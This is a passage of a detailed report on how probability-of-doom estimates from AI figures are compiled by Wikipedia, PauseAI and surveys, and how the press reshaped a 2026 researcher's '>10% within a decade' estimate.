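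Musk's entry gained its extra ten percentage points during the same four weeks, but its reference did not change. PauseAI had probably stopped using its older, higher figure for him about a year earlier, so that figure now seems a less likely source of the 30%.

Hinton's row also lost a footnote between May and June. The footnote gave a time horizon of thirty years and the condition that AI is not "strongly regulated". Since August the row has had two labelled figures, which is an improvement, but it still has no time horizon.

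Each person gets one row, so a new estimate normally replaces the old one. Mowshowitz's 60 percent came from an interview in August 2023, and editors replaced it with the 70 percent he gave in September 2025. They also changed Vitalik Buterin's figure from 10 to 12 percent. These updates are correct and keep the table current, but a reader of the latest version can't see that either man's figure used to be lower. Such changes are probably the most useful thing a long-running table could record, since the same person is at least likely to mean roughly the same thing by "doom" both times. Only Hendrycks's footnote mentions an earlier figure, showing that he went from about 20 percent to above 80 in two years.

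Most of the recent changes have improved the table. The number of footnotes more than doubled between March and November 2026, and the table again lists Bengio's estimate as 20 percent. In October 2026, editors added footnotes quoting blog posts by Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, the former head of Open Philanthropy. They had previously relied on a magazine article for Karnofsky.

### Who gets a row

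A person in the table must have said something about p(doom) in a place that editors can cite, and an editor must have thought it worth adding. Expertise in AI isn't required. The streamer Destiny has a row, and so does 15, who is listed first because numerals sort before letters. In a first post on 9 September 2026, 15 gave only the figure and dismissed the "hype" about doomsday. A day later 15 specified the event and the deadline, which few of the better-known people in the table have done as clearly.

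The 39 people in the table can be roughly grouped by what they are best known for. Eleven have run or worked for companies that build AI, and another eleven work on AI safety or campaign about it. Six are journalists, writers or broadcasters, four are other academics in computing, four come from investment or the wider software business, and two are philosophers. Khan is the only public official and apparently the only woman.

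People who think the question is silly are less likely to have a row in the table, because they tend not to answer with a number. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell was LeCun's partner in the 2023 debate, and the viewer's summary gives her estimate of the risk as "negligible", which is at least as clear as his remark about asteroids. LeCun has a row and Mitchell doesn't, perhaps only because nobody has turned "negligible" into a percentage. People who have spent years worrying about AI are more likely to have a row, because they get invited to talk about it and will sooner or later give a figure on a podcast.

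The article contains a rough check on this. The table's median is 20 percent, while the 2023 AI Impacts survey, cited a few lines above it, has a median of 5 percent. The two aren't strictly comparable, since the table mixes many events and horizons, and several of its figures are much newer than the survey. But the survey included researchers who had never spoken publicly about doom and so can't appear in the table.

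News also affects who is added to the table. Nine people joined or rejoined it between March and November 2026, and four of them, including Hubinger, Aaronson and the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, have entries dated September or October, during and after the attention to Hubinger's post. Their figures range from below 1 percent to 50 percent, so unlike the additions of May 2025, they didn't push the table in one direction.

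Some people also disappear from the table without having withdrawn their estimates. Eli Lifland was listed in 2025 at about 35 to 40 percent and described as a "top competitive superforecaster", meaning someone with an unusually good record of predicting events. By March 2026 his row was gone, along with that of Paul Crowley, a computer scientist at Anthropic. "Notable" on Wikipedia usually means that a person deserves their own article, and editors may have removed the two men for failing that test. The rule is reasonable for an encyclopedia, but it favors famous people, and in Lifland's case it may have excluded one of the few people in the table with a track record in forecasting.

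## PauseAI's ranked list

PauseAI's list, which has no notability requirement, still includes Eli Lifland, who no longer has a row in Wikipedia's table. In the copy of 5 May 2026, 22 of the 31 entries are individuals, four are survey results and five are other dangers, such as a shark attack. All are ranked in one column, with the highest percentage at the top.

PauseAI campaigns for a pause in AI development and for ways to stop anyone from creating a superintelligence. In May 2023 it organised a protest at Microsoft in Brussels to demand a summit on a pause. PauseAI's index of posts now includes national chapters, campaign pages and a London protest that the group calls the largest ever on AI safety.

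Above the list, PauseAI defines p(doom) as the probability of "very bad outcomes" from AI. It says people most often mean an AI takeover, but that other disasters count too, such as a cyberattack that makes society collapse. It warns that speakers use different definitions and often give no time horizon, "which makes comparing a bit difficult". Each percentage links to its source. Below the list, PauseAI tells readers that, whatever their own p(doom), they probably don't want AI companies to gamble with everyone's future, and asks them to join.

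The five other dangers divide the list into bands. The table's last column gives published figures for some entries. Many of them also appear in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a paper that cites PauseAI and Wikipedia for its own list of estimates.

| Ranked above | Entries, highest first | Some published figures |
|---|---|---|
| Ten trigger pulls at Russian roulette | Roman Yampolskiy, Eliezer Yudkowsky | Yampolskiy 99.9%, Yudkowsky >95% |
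| A gunshot wound to the chest | Dan Hendrycks, Daniel Kokotajlo, Zvi Mowshowitz, Holden Karnofsky, Emad Mostaque, Jan Leike, Paul Christiano, "AI engineer", Joep Meindertsma, Eli Lifland | Hendrycks >80%, Christiano 46%, Meindertsma 40% |
| One trigger pull at Russian roulette | Scott Alexander, AI safety researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, Emmett Shear, Reid Hoffman, Yoshua Bengio, Dario Amodei | Bengio 20%, Amodei 10–25% |
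| BASE jumping every week for a year | Lina Khan, Elon Musk, machine learning researchers, Vitalik Buterin, Nate Silver | Khan 15%, Buterin 10%, Silver 5–10% |
| The yearly risk of a shark attack | Superforecasters, Yann LeCun | Superforecasters 0.38%, LeCun <0.01% |

People who gave a range are hard to rank. Leike's is 10 to 90 percent, which rules out little besides near-certainty either way. He comes directly after Mostaque, who gave a single figure of 50 percent, so PauseAI presumably ranked him by the midpoint of his range.

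### Roulette, gunshots and sharks

A single pull in Russian roulette has a 1 in 6 chance of death, or about 17 percent. If the player spins the cylinder before every pull, the chance of dying within ten pulls is 1 − (5/6)^10, or about 84 percent, which fits the row's place between Yudkowsky and Hendrycks. Without the extra spins, the bullet would come up by the sixth pull, so death would be certain and the row would belong above Yampolskiy.

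The roulette figures follow from the design of the gun. The other three come from things people can count, such as patients who die of chest wounds. BASE jumpers parachute from fixed objects like cliffs and buildings. If one jump in 2,500 were fatal (an invented rate), 52 jumps would carry a risk of 1 − (1 − 1/2,500)^52, or about 2 percent. Anyone who doubted the rate could count jumps and deaths, but nobody can check Khan's 15 percent that way. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, similarly argues in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable.

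The dangers also have a clear event and exposure, which most of the people's figures lack. But the rows cover different periods. The shark row is a risk per year, roulette takes a few minutes, and most of the people gave no period. Someone who BASE jumped every week for 75 years at the invented death rate would have a 79 percent chance of dying, which would move the row from near the bottom of the list to just under Hendrycks.

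Globaia's *How It Could Go*, a set of charts about possible AI futures, converts some of the forecasts to yearly risks by assuming a constant risk over the 75 years to 2100. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent becomes about 1 in 20,000 a year. A yearly risk of shark attack should be compared with that figure, though extinction would still be a different kind of event from a shark attack, which people can survive.

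The comparisons do help readers grasp the size of a percentage. Fifteen percent, which can sound modest in conversation, is close to the one-in-six risk of a single pull in Russian roulette. Bengio calls the current path "playing Russian roulette with humanity" in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, and his own estimate of 20 percent is slightly higher than that risk.

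However, PauseAI chose dangers that few people would accept. Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity*, quote James Hammitt, the director of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, as saying that people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones. The list omits familiar risks, such as a lifetime of driving, and it omits surgery. An operation with a 15 percent death rate would rank beside Khan's estimate, and a patient might sensibly agree to it if the disease were worse. Much of the dispute is about whether building AI is more like roulette or surgery, and PauseAI's choice of comparisons suggests an answer before the reader has thought about it.

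### Averages among the individuals

The entry labelled "AI engineer" is a survey average rather than one person's estimate, and PauseAI admits in a note that the survey's method "may be flawed". The row for AI safety researchers averages the answers of 44 people in 2021, apparently those who answered Rob Bensinger's two survey questions. Both questions covered outcomes in which nobody dies, and fewer than four in ten of the people he asked replied. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* pointed out that three earlier anonymous surveys had produced notably lower averages for somewhat similar questions.

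Who is surveyed can affect the result more than anything else about a survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience, who had chosen to attend an event on the subject, gave a mean of 50.5 percent before it began. AI researchers had given a mean of 16.2 percent on nearly the same question. The audience's mean would rank in the top third of PauseAI's list.

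The figure for machine learning researchers is a mean from 2023, according to its note, which also gives medians of 5 to 10 percent, depending on the question. A few very high answers can pull a mean far above the median. For example, if nine researchers answered 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 30 and 76 percent, the median would be 5 and the mean 14.4. The 2023 AI Impacts survey found the same median and mean for a catastrophe within 100 years. If the highest answer in the example were 30 instead of 76, the mean would fall to 9.3 and the median would still be 5.

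The real answers were similarly lopsided. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent for the version of the question without a deadline. The mean is a reasonable summary if the high answers deserve their full weight. But a reader who sees "machine learning researchers" just below Musk will probably picture a typical researcher, and the median answer in 2023 was 5 percent. Using the median would move the row below Buterin and Silver.

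These results are out of date. AI Impacts published a newer survey in September 2026, four months after this copy of the list. In it, researchers again answered the question without a deadline.

| Survey and question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| 2023, no deadline | 5% | 16.2% |
| December 2024, no deadline | 10% | 18.3% |

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the newer survey, describes how AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 were left after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less there. The answers were more than 18 months old when published, so they predate the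 models and incidents that made the subject news in 2026.

The median doubled from 5 to 10 percent between the two surveys, while the mean for the same question rose by only about two points. Because people like round numbers, the median can jump this much when a fairly small group changes its answers. Portfolio reports that 51 percent of respondents in the newer survey gave at least 10 percent, with three versions of the question combined. In 2023 the share was between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the version. If slightly fewer people had said 10 percent, the headline rise would have been smaller. The researchers also still disagree widely. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the quartiles were 1, 10 and 25 percent.

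If PauseAI replaced the 2023 mean with the new mean, machine learning researchers would move above Khan, Musk and the odds of dying in one round of Russian roulette, to about Amodei's level. If it used the new median, they would be level with Buterin.

PauseAI's figure for superforecasters is the median from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. Half of them put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent or less. PauseAI therefore ranks one group by its mean and another by its median, which makes the gap between them look larger than it would with the same statistic for both. The tournament's AI experts, whose 3 percent is about eight times the superforecasters' figure, appear only in a note and have no row of their own. The note also gives their 12 percent for an AI "catastrophe", but omits the deadline that the tournament specified. Answers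 on AI extinction ranged from less than one in a million to 37 percent, even without the highest and lowest 5 percent of answers and the people who answered exactly zero.

### Yampolskiy's eight nines

An early preview build of the list did not include Yampolskiy and ended with Yudkowsky as its most pessimistic entry. On 12 March 2024, Yampolskiy posted "I am at 99.999999%" on X, followed by a link to PauseAI's list. A later build places him beyond Yudkowsky as the most pessimistic entry. TechRadar put his number under its headline the next month, and TweakTown used it in the headline *AI safety expert predicts a 99.999999% chance of p(doom)*. Wikipedia's November 2026 table cites the post for the upper end of his range, 99.9 to 99.999999 percent.

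He saw a ranking of other people's numbers, with no question to answer, and gave his own place in it. His figure then appeared on that list, in a news story and on another list. All three come from one post, but someone who reads them all may take them for separate pieces of evidence.

The lower end of Yampolskiy's Wikipedia range, 99.9 percent, comes from an appearance on the Lex Fridman Podcast reported in Windows Central's *Will AI end humanity?* The two numbers look almost the same in a ranking, but 99.9 percent leaves humanity 1 chance in 1,000 and 99.999999 percent leaves 1 in 100 million. The odds of doom differ by a factor of about 100,000. Multiplying the odds in LeCun's 0.01 percent estimate by the same factor would raise it to about 91 percent. Yampolskiy is unlikely to have had evidence for that difference, so the extra nines are probably emphasis. A copy of Wikipedia's table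 from May 2025 had only the 99.9 percent, and an editor later added the more extreme figure from the older post.

Researchers have also started to use the lists as sources. *The AI Risk Spectrum* includes a list, in roughly descending order, that puts Musk at 10 to 30 percent. Musk isn't known to have given that figure, but it is now in the academic literature. The figure must come from Wikipedia, because Musk's position on PauseAI's list is too low to match it.

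Lists like PauseAI's may next include estimates from AI models. In November 2026 Kauk asked 241 language models the survey question that sets no deadline, and their median answer was 10 percent. The middle 90 percent of models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a much narrower range than the researchers' 0 to 70. Kauk doubts that the answers are independent judgments and thinks they probably echo the models' training data, including published polls. About 18 percent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or something similar. Nothing connects the answers to PauseAI's list specifically, but an editor who added "AI models: 10%" to it would probably be counting the surveys twice.

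### Drafts and translations

PauseAI's public page probably once began with its lowest figures. Copies of its preview builds from October and November 2024 start with LeCun and end with Yampolskiy, the reverse of the May 2026 order, and include none of the other dangers. Developers use preview builds to check changes before publishing them, so these copies don't prove what visitors to the public page saw. However, *Classement p(doom) des scientifiques*, the translation by PauseAI's French chapter, Pause IA, also starts with LeCun, and a translator would have had little reason to reverse the order. Without an archived copy of the public page from that time, the change of order is no evidence about what PauseAI wanted readers to feel.

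In the earliest preview of the list, which has 19 entries, three people have notes that specify what their figure means. Hinton's figure is for extinction within thirty years without regulation, Buterin's "specifically means AI takeover", and Christiano's rises to 50 percent with human-level AI. In the May 2026 list, none of the 22 people has a note with a deadline or a condition. The general warning above the list has the same wording in both versions.

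Christiano also moved a long way, from between Khan and Amodei in the early preview to above Meindertsma's 40 percent by May 2026. He may not have changed his mind, because he had published several estimates in April 2023. He gave about 20 percent each for human extinction and an AI takeover as a result of building powerful AI, and close to 50 percent for humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building it. His early place on the list roughly fits the 20 percent estimates, and his later place fits the 50 percent one.

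The French title describes the list as a ranking of scientists, though it includes Musk, Khan and Buterin. The translation also changes the meaning of a note on Meindertsma, PauseAI's founder. The English note says the remaining 60 percent of his estimate "consists largely of 'we can pause'", meaning that most of his hope lies in a pause. The French version says that the remaining 60 percent *think* a pause is possible, which mistakes his probability for a share of people.

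### Whether the order matters

PauseAI accurately warns that comparison is "a bit difficult," but it still ranks 31 entries below the warning. Other compilers have avoided this problem. A table by AI Impacts lists Toby Ord twice, at 10 percent for an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120 and at 20 percent for humanity not surviving in charge of its future if something more intelligent appears this century. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* groups people by whether they think external controls on AI can work.

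The campaigners can reply that their appeal doesn't depend on the order. If a 1 percent risk of killing everyone is already unacceptable, it makes no difference whether Amodei ranks above Musk. A reader of Hanania's article remarked that 2 percent and 17 percent warrant very similar policies, since in either case people should try to cut the risk by a few orders of magnitude. *Quick polls on AGI doom* asks for the lowest p(doom) at which developing AGI would be unacceptable, the threshold on which this argument depends. One commenter there thought the exact estimate hardly matters unless it is extreme.

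Safety limits for other technologies offer a rough test of which estimates on the list support the campaigners' case. According to Globaia, the accepted limit for an existing dam is a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure per year. The tournament experts' 3 percent by 2100 is about 1 in 2,500 a year, four times that limit. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent works out to half the limit, but a dam failure is a local disaster, while a 0.38 percent chance of killing 8.3 billion people amounts to about 32 million expected deaths. If one accepts the estimates, the case is therefore strong for nearly every row, including the superforecasters'. It is weakest for LeCun, because 0.01 percent over the same 75 years would be about 1 in 750,000 a year, and the result then depends on whether anyone can tell such a small probability from zero.

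Even a high p(doom) doesn't show that a pause is the right response, because it doesn't measure how much a pause would reduce the danger or what people would lose by waiting. The researchers in the newer AI Impacts survey, whose median was 10 percent, split almost evenly on which pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Portfolio reports that 34 percent chose a faster pace, 34 percent a slower one and 29 percent the current one. Of the same researchers, 72 percent wanted more research on AI safety.

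Low figures are no better as an argument against regulation. As another of Hanania's readers pointed out, some forecasters may give them because they expect governments to step in. Suppose Meindertsma, who gives 40 percent, thinks a pause has an even chance of happening and would remove the danger completely. His figure would then imply an 80 percent chance of doom without a pause, which would rank him beside Hendrycks, eight places higher.

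## Press round-ups and shared charts in September 2026

Wikipedia's editors and PauseAI gathered their figures over several years. In September 2026, a researcher at Anthropic posted a new estimate on X, and journalists reported it alongside many of the older figures.

### Coxon's deadline and Hubinger's percentage

Jacob Coxon, who was 27, worked on pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from a huge body of text. He had done this for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, the last four months at Anthropic, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. On the evening of 8 September he announced his resignation in a thread of seven posts, according to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". In a later post, quoted in full in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger*,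 he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

That sentence has an event and a deadline but no percentage. Coxon was also reporting what other people believe, and "could" is weak enough that a colleague who put the chance at 1 percent might have agreed with the sentence.

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, which studies how future AI systems might behave in harmful ways and tests safeguards. He quoted Coxon's sentence in a post 83 minutes later, according to the times shown in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026). He confirmed that he and others at the company sincerely thought AI was capable of wiping out humanity, and he gave his own estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. In a follow-up, he called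 the risk from present models low and said he worried about a superintelligence that emerges once AI systems improve themselves.

Hubinger's statement is better specified than most entries in the lists. It refers to the death of all humans within ten years, and the post is dated. But ">10%" is only a lower limit, so it is consistent with both 11 percent and 90 percent. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that Hubinger was giving his own view and that Anthropic had not officially assigned a probability to extinction.

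Financial Express also puts quotation marks around a paraphrase, "greater than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans". Taken literally, this is the chance that AI becomes *able* to kill everyone, which must be at least as high as the chance that it does. Hubinger almost certainly meant the chance that it happens, because he had just said that he and his colleagues already believed AI could do it.

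Axios reported over 110 million views for Coxon's resignation post on 9 September, and paddo reported 169 million for the thread four days later. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's similar post when he left OpenAI in May 2024, and about 1 million in 48 hours for Mrinank Sharma's when he left Anthropic in February 2026. Coxon's sentence about the end of the decade was in a separate post, which had 24.1 million views in the copy that Zeteo embedded on 10 September. Hubinger's post had 40.2 million there. Mint gave more than 125 million views for the "end of the decade" sentence, but that is probably the count for the thread's opening post. The percentage therefore seems to have reached more people than the deadline did, though a view on X only means that a post appeared on someone's screen.

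### Ten years shortened to four

Hubinger's horizon ends in September 2036, while Coxon's ends with the decade, three or four years after his post, depending on whether the decade includes 2030.

Some reporters kept the two separate. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans* includes both "more than 10%" and "within the next decade" in its first sentence. Maxwell (2026) dropped "more than" from the headline, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, but her summary for the San Francisco news site SFist kept the ten years. It also added a condition, "without proper safeguards", that was not in Hubinger's posts. His figure was unconditional, so it presumably already allowed for some chance that safeguards work. He would probably have given a higher number if he had assumed no safeguards, so the added condition makes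 him look less worried than he is.

Other writers attached Coxon's deadline to Hubinger's percentage. On 11 September, one of the three summary points at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* gave a more than 10 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity "this decade", while the article below had "within the next decade". In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, published in her chart newsletter Not-Ship, Shendruk (2026) quoted Hubinger's sentence correctly, but a few lines later described the figure as the chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030". Both versions were still on the page on 16 September, the day she published it. paddo likewise summarised Hubinger's view as over 10 percent "this decade".

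A headline on Auton AI News, a small website, differs most from the original. *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) combines Hubinger's number with Coxon's name and deadline into a forecast that neither man had given. The list of key points under the headline gives Hubinger's figure correctly.

The two time horizons are easy to confuse because Hubinger had quoted Coxon's post, so "by the end of the decade" and "within the next decade" appeared on the same screen, under the words "Jacob is correct here". Shendruk, Chen and the Los Angeles Times all gave the right horizon somewhere on the page but changed it in their summaries. Readers who look only at headlines and summary points are therefore more likely to get the wrong one.

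The change matters because, if the yearly risk were constant, a 10 percent chance over ten years would mean only about 4 percent by the end of 2030. A 10 percent chance by the end of 2030 would mean about 22 percent over ten years, more than double Hubinger's lower limit. But constant risk fits Hubinger's views as badly as Hinton's, because both men fear a system that does not exist yet. Much of Hubinger's 10 percent could fall before 2030 if he expects that system in 2028, but almost none of it would if he expects it in 2033. His post doesn't give a date for superintelligence, so nobody can work out his figure for 2030 from it.

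Press coverage also changed Coxon's own deadline. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that he "tightened the clock" in later interviews, because he told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. But that date is for a different event, since people could lose control of AI in 2027 and still be alive in 2030. In the same round of interviews, Coxon told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction.

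### Old figures beside a new one

Hubinger's post was short, so editors who wanted a longer article could add earlier statements by more famous people. Axios did this on 9 September to show that his position was not new, and published an explainer with a similar list the same day. The table includes some of the figures from these two articles and from round-ups by Fortune, Zeteo and International Business Times. A dash means that the round-up gave no specifics alongside the figure.

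| Round-up | Figure | When the speaker gave it | Event | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, extinction debate | Hubinger, over 10% | That week | Human extinction | Next decade |
| Axios, extinction debate | Hinton, 10–20% | 2024 or later | Human extinction | – |
| Axios, extinction debate | Amodei, 25% | September 2025 | Things going "really, really badly" | – |
| Axios, explainer | Yampolskiy, 99.99% | 2024, with other numbers of nines | – | – |
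| Axios, explainer | Musk, around 20% | 2023 to 2025 | – | – |
| Lichtenberg, Fortune | Hinton, 10–20% | 2024 or later | AI-driven catastrophe | – |
| Zeteo | Hubinger, >10% | That week | AI killing all humans | Next decade |
| International Business Times, five experts | Hinton, 10% | That week | AI killing all humans | A decade |

Only the figures from that week have a time horizon. The older ones either never had one or were reprinted without it, and most were also undated. Axios did mention that Amodei gave his figure "last year". Lichtenberg wrongly dated Hinton's 10 to 20 percent to Hinton's departure from Google in May 2023. Hinton's figure that year was about 10 percent, and he isn't known to have given the range before 2024. A reader of Fortune would conclude that Hinton's estimate had stayed the same for three years.

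The 99.99 percent attributed to Yampolskiy matches neither of his known figures, 99.9 and 99.999999 percent. Windows Central's *ChatGPT downplays AI's threat to humanity* gives 99.999999. Most readers will take all three to mean "certain", but the variation suggests that people copied the figure from memory or from each other.

The round-ups also present connected opinions as separate ones. On Newsnight, Hinton was responding to Hubinger's estimate when he called 10 percent "not an unreasonable estimate". Zeteo says he called it a reasonable estimate, which is slightly stronger, and prints Hubinger's own post further down. A reader may think that two experts arrived at 10 percent independently. Musk has similarly said that he probably agrees with Hinton, and Axios lists both men as support for Hubinger. This fits Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's theory of the availability cascade, which Lichtenberg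 discusses. In a cascade, a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it, whatever the evidence for it. Lichtenberg adds that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence either way.

Neither Axios article includes survey results. The median of 5 percent from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, or the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, would have given readers some idea of how unusual the famous people's estimates are. The explainer includes LeCun as a sceptic, but he gave a comparison with nuclear war rather than a percentage, so every number in that article is 10 percent or higher.

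Zeteo instead selected nine researchers and executives who had spoken up within 72 hours. It embedded their posts, so readers can see each person's exact words, the date and the number of views. Most of the posts contain no probability. Anna Wang of Anthropic wrote that Coxon's view was common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know what his probabilities were "on literal extinction", but that humanity would be quite lucky to avoid all the ways AI could go badly. Wolfe's answer has no number to rank, but it separates extinction from other bad outcomes more clearly than most of the percentages do. Zeteo's headline overstates what Wolfe wrote by describing all nine as warning that AI could kill everyone "very soon".

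International Business Times gave few percentages in its piece on five experts. It quoted what Bengio had told Canada's House of Commons in March instead of his 2023 estimate of 20 percent, and for Yudkowsky it used the title of his book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This makes the five hard to compare, but readers get a better idea of what each of them currently believes.

### One in five

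The Business Times headline *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* continues with a question about what we should do with "the remaining four". The article gives Hinton's estimate as 10 to 20 percent within the next 30 years, so the headline uses the top of his range.

The headline also leaves out the thirty-year period. The text includes it but doesn't date Hinton's figure, so a reader in September 2026 would count forward to 2056. The period comes from reports of a December 2024 interview, so it ends in 2054.

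Headline writers had treated Amodei's range in the same way in 2023, when they reported his 10 to 25 percent as "one in four". SFist, the Los Angeles Times and Chen made Hubinger sound calmer by shortening ">10%" to "10%" in their headlines, which turned a lower limit into a best guess. Writers seem to want one round number, and whether the result is more or less alarming depends on what the speaker originally said.

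### Charts and lists that people pass on

A table in Shendruk's newsletter, headed "Everyone who's anyone has a p(doom)", lists Sam Altman at above 0 percent, Amodei at 10–25, Musk at 10–30, Dan Hendrycks at above 80 and Yudkowsky at above 95. It gives each person's job but not the date of the estimate, the event it refers to or the time horizon. Shendruk defines p(doom) as the probability that AI causes human extinction, so her readers will assume that Amodei puts extinction at 10 to 25 percent, although he was talking about a catastrophe on the scale of civilization.

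She doesn't name a source for the table, but the figures probably came from Wikipedia. All five match, including 30 percent for Musk, which he isn't known to have said. An editor added that number to his Wikipedia row in 2025 without explaining it, and it now appears in an article arguing that readers shouldn't trust such numbers.

Shendruk's other chart on the subject, which covers AI-caused extinction by 2100, is much better labelled. It shows the range of answers and the median for each group, and has a note that the axis is nonstandard. The data come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which had 169 experts and forecasters. In nearly every group the answers ran from 0 to about 75 percent, and the highest median, for general experts on existential risk, was 4.75 percent. Shendruk claims that no survey since has matched the tournament's scale. That may be true of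 the effort each participant put in, but the AI Impacts surveys had many more respondents.

Hanania also reprinted survey charts that month. He found one of them, from 2022, in an article by the economist Scott Sumner. After passing through at least two writers, the chart still had its event and horizon, extinction by 2100. Hanania describes the experts' answers as spread roughly evenly from 0.1 to 100 percent on a logarithmic scale, where the distance from 0.1 to 1 is the same as from 10 to 100. The middle of an even spread on that scale is √(0.1 × 100), or about 3 percent. The tournament's AI experts had a median of 3 percent, so the chart may well show their answers. The chart is far more informative than the median alone because it shows that about a third of the experts were below 1 percent and another third were above 10 percent.

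His other chart, of the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, is about extinction or extreme disempowerment and has no deadline. It covers more outcomes and more time than the first chart, and a different group of people answered. When the charts are shown side by side, these differences could make it look as if experts became more worried in the meantime, though some of them may have.

Globaia's interactive chart, *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, has the most careful design. It has separate bands for surveys, individual estimates and people who have discussed the risk without giving a number, along with the safety limits for other technologies. The band for people without a number solves a problem that Wikipedia's table has with entries like Pichai's. A dashed arrow marks an estimate that its author has revised. Hovering over a row shows the wording, date and citation, but these appear only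 on the live page, so a screenshot shows the dots and names without them.

Someone promoting a search tool for statements about AI safety posted a list on the Effective Altruism Forum called *P(doom) ranges from 10% to 99% depending on who you ask*. The post describes its contents as timestamped arguments from primary sources. It lists Sundar Pichai's estimate as about 10 percent, but Pichai gave no number in his interview with Lex Fridman. Fridman said 10 percent just before asking him the question, and the list apparently attributed that figure to Pichai. When somebody asked about the post's downvotes, a commenter suggested that the title left out the many people who give a lower figure or refuse to give one.

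None of these charts and lists comes with a count of how many people shared it. In 2025, Windows Central wrote about a picture posted on Reddit, but it was apparently a comparison of threats to humanity as rated by ChatGPT, with climate-induced collapse above AI, and it didn't rank people.

### Objections to quoting the numbers

Shendruk's main objection is that p(doom) is "a hunch with a percent sign". Rain forecasts are based on physics and centuries of records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash on a hundred years of aviation data, but AI has never caused an extinction. She thinks combining many people's guesses only turns a lot of baseless numbers into one. Readers trust the figure because they trust the speaker's reputation. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* similarly complains that journalists hardly asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, and assumed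 that the technology's makers must know best.

Even if all of this is true, the figure can still be news, as evidence about Hubinger and his employer. The public has an interest in knowing that the man in charge of alignment science at a leading AI company thinks the technology has a more than one in ten chance of killing everyone, and that he still works there. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* takes roughly this position. It dismisses the probabilities as spitballing by a very strange community, but advises readers on the left not to dismiss the warnings as marketing. Reporters can present the figure as one person's view by writing "researcher says" in the headline, as CBS News and SFist did. The Los Angeles Times instead asked whether there is "really a 10% chance", which nobody can answer.

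Shendruk also argues that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, and that someone usually profits from the distraction. Her examples of harm include a self-driving car that struck a child in California and a deepfake fraud that cost an 86-year-old woman nearly $1 million. The AI Incident Database has more than 1,600 such cases, though she admits that its data are very imprecise. Lichtenberg's account suggests that extinction has not crowded out other worries, and he thinks anger over them made people more willing to listen to Coxon. Public opinion had turned against data centres months before Coxon's thread, and 77 percent of people in a recent Reuters/Ipsos poll were worried about electricity prices. It is too early to know whether people will stop caring about these other problems.

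In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) make a narrower criticism, directed at governments. They think numerical forecasts are generally good and don't accuse forecasters of meaning to mislead. But they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability must be able to explain where it came from, unlike someone giving odds on a horse race, and that it can't do so for AI extinction. However, a government that does nothing also relies on a judgment about the danger, and low estimates have no better method behind them than high ones. Narayanan and Kapoor partly acknowledge this when they write that by the time there is concrete evidence, it may be too late.

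In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the software engineer Jake Gold (2026) asks researchers at AI companies to stop giving numbers at all. He argues that most people hear "10%" from an "alignment science lead" as an expert's measurement. Epidemiologists had populations to study and earlier outbreaks to compare during the COVID pandemic, but Hubinger has nothing like that, and he only graduated from college in 2019. Axios similarly argues that 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a lab, but passengers who heard it from Boeing's head of safety before takeoff would want to get off the plane.

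Gold accepts that a probability can help people compare beliefs, but he wants researchers to warn people in words instead. He writes, "Of course AI poses serious risks," and Hubinger would agree. But if both stopped there, nobody could tell that they disagree strongly. Hubinger's percentage, though rough, distinguishes his view from that of people who take AI seriously but put extinction at one in a thousand. A commenter under the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* writes that many people used to dismiss arguments about human extinction as mathematical blackmail, because they seemed to justify unlimited spending on a minuscule chance. Figures like 10 percent made it clear that worried people did not think the chance was minuscule.

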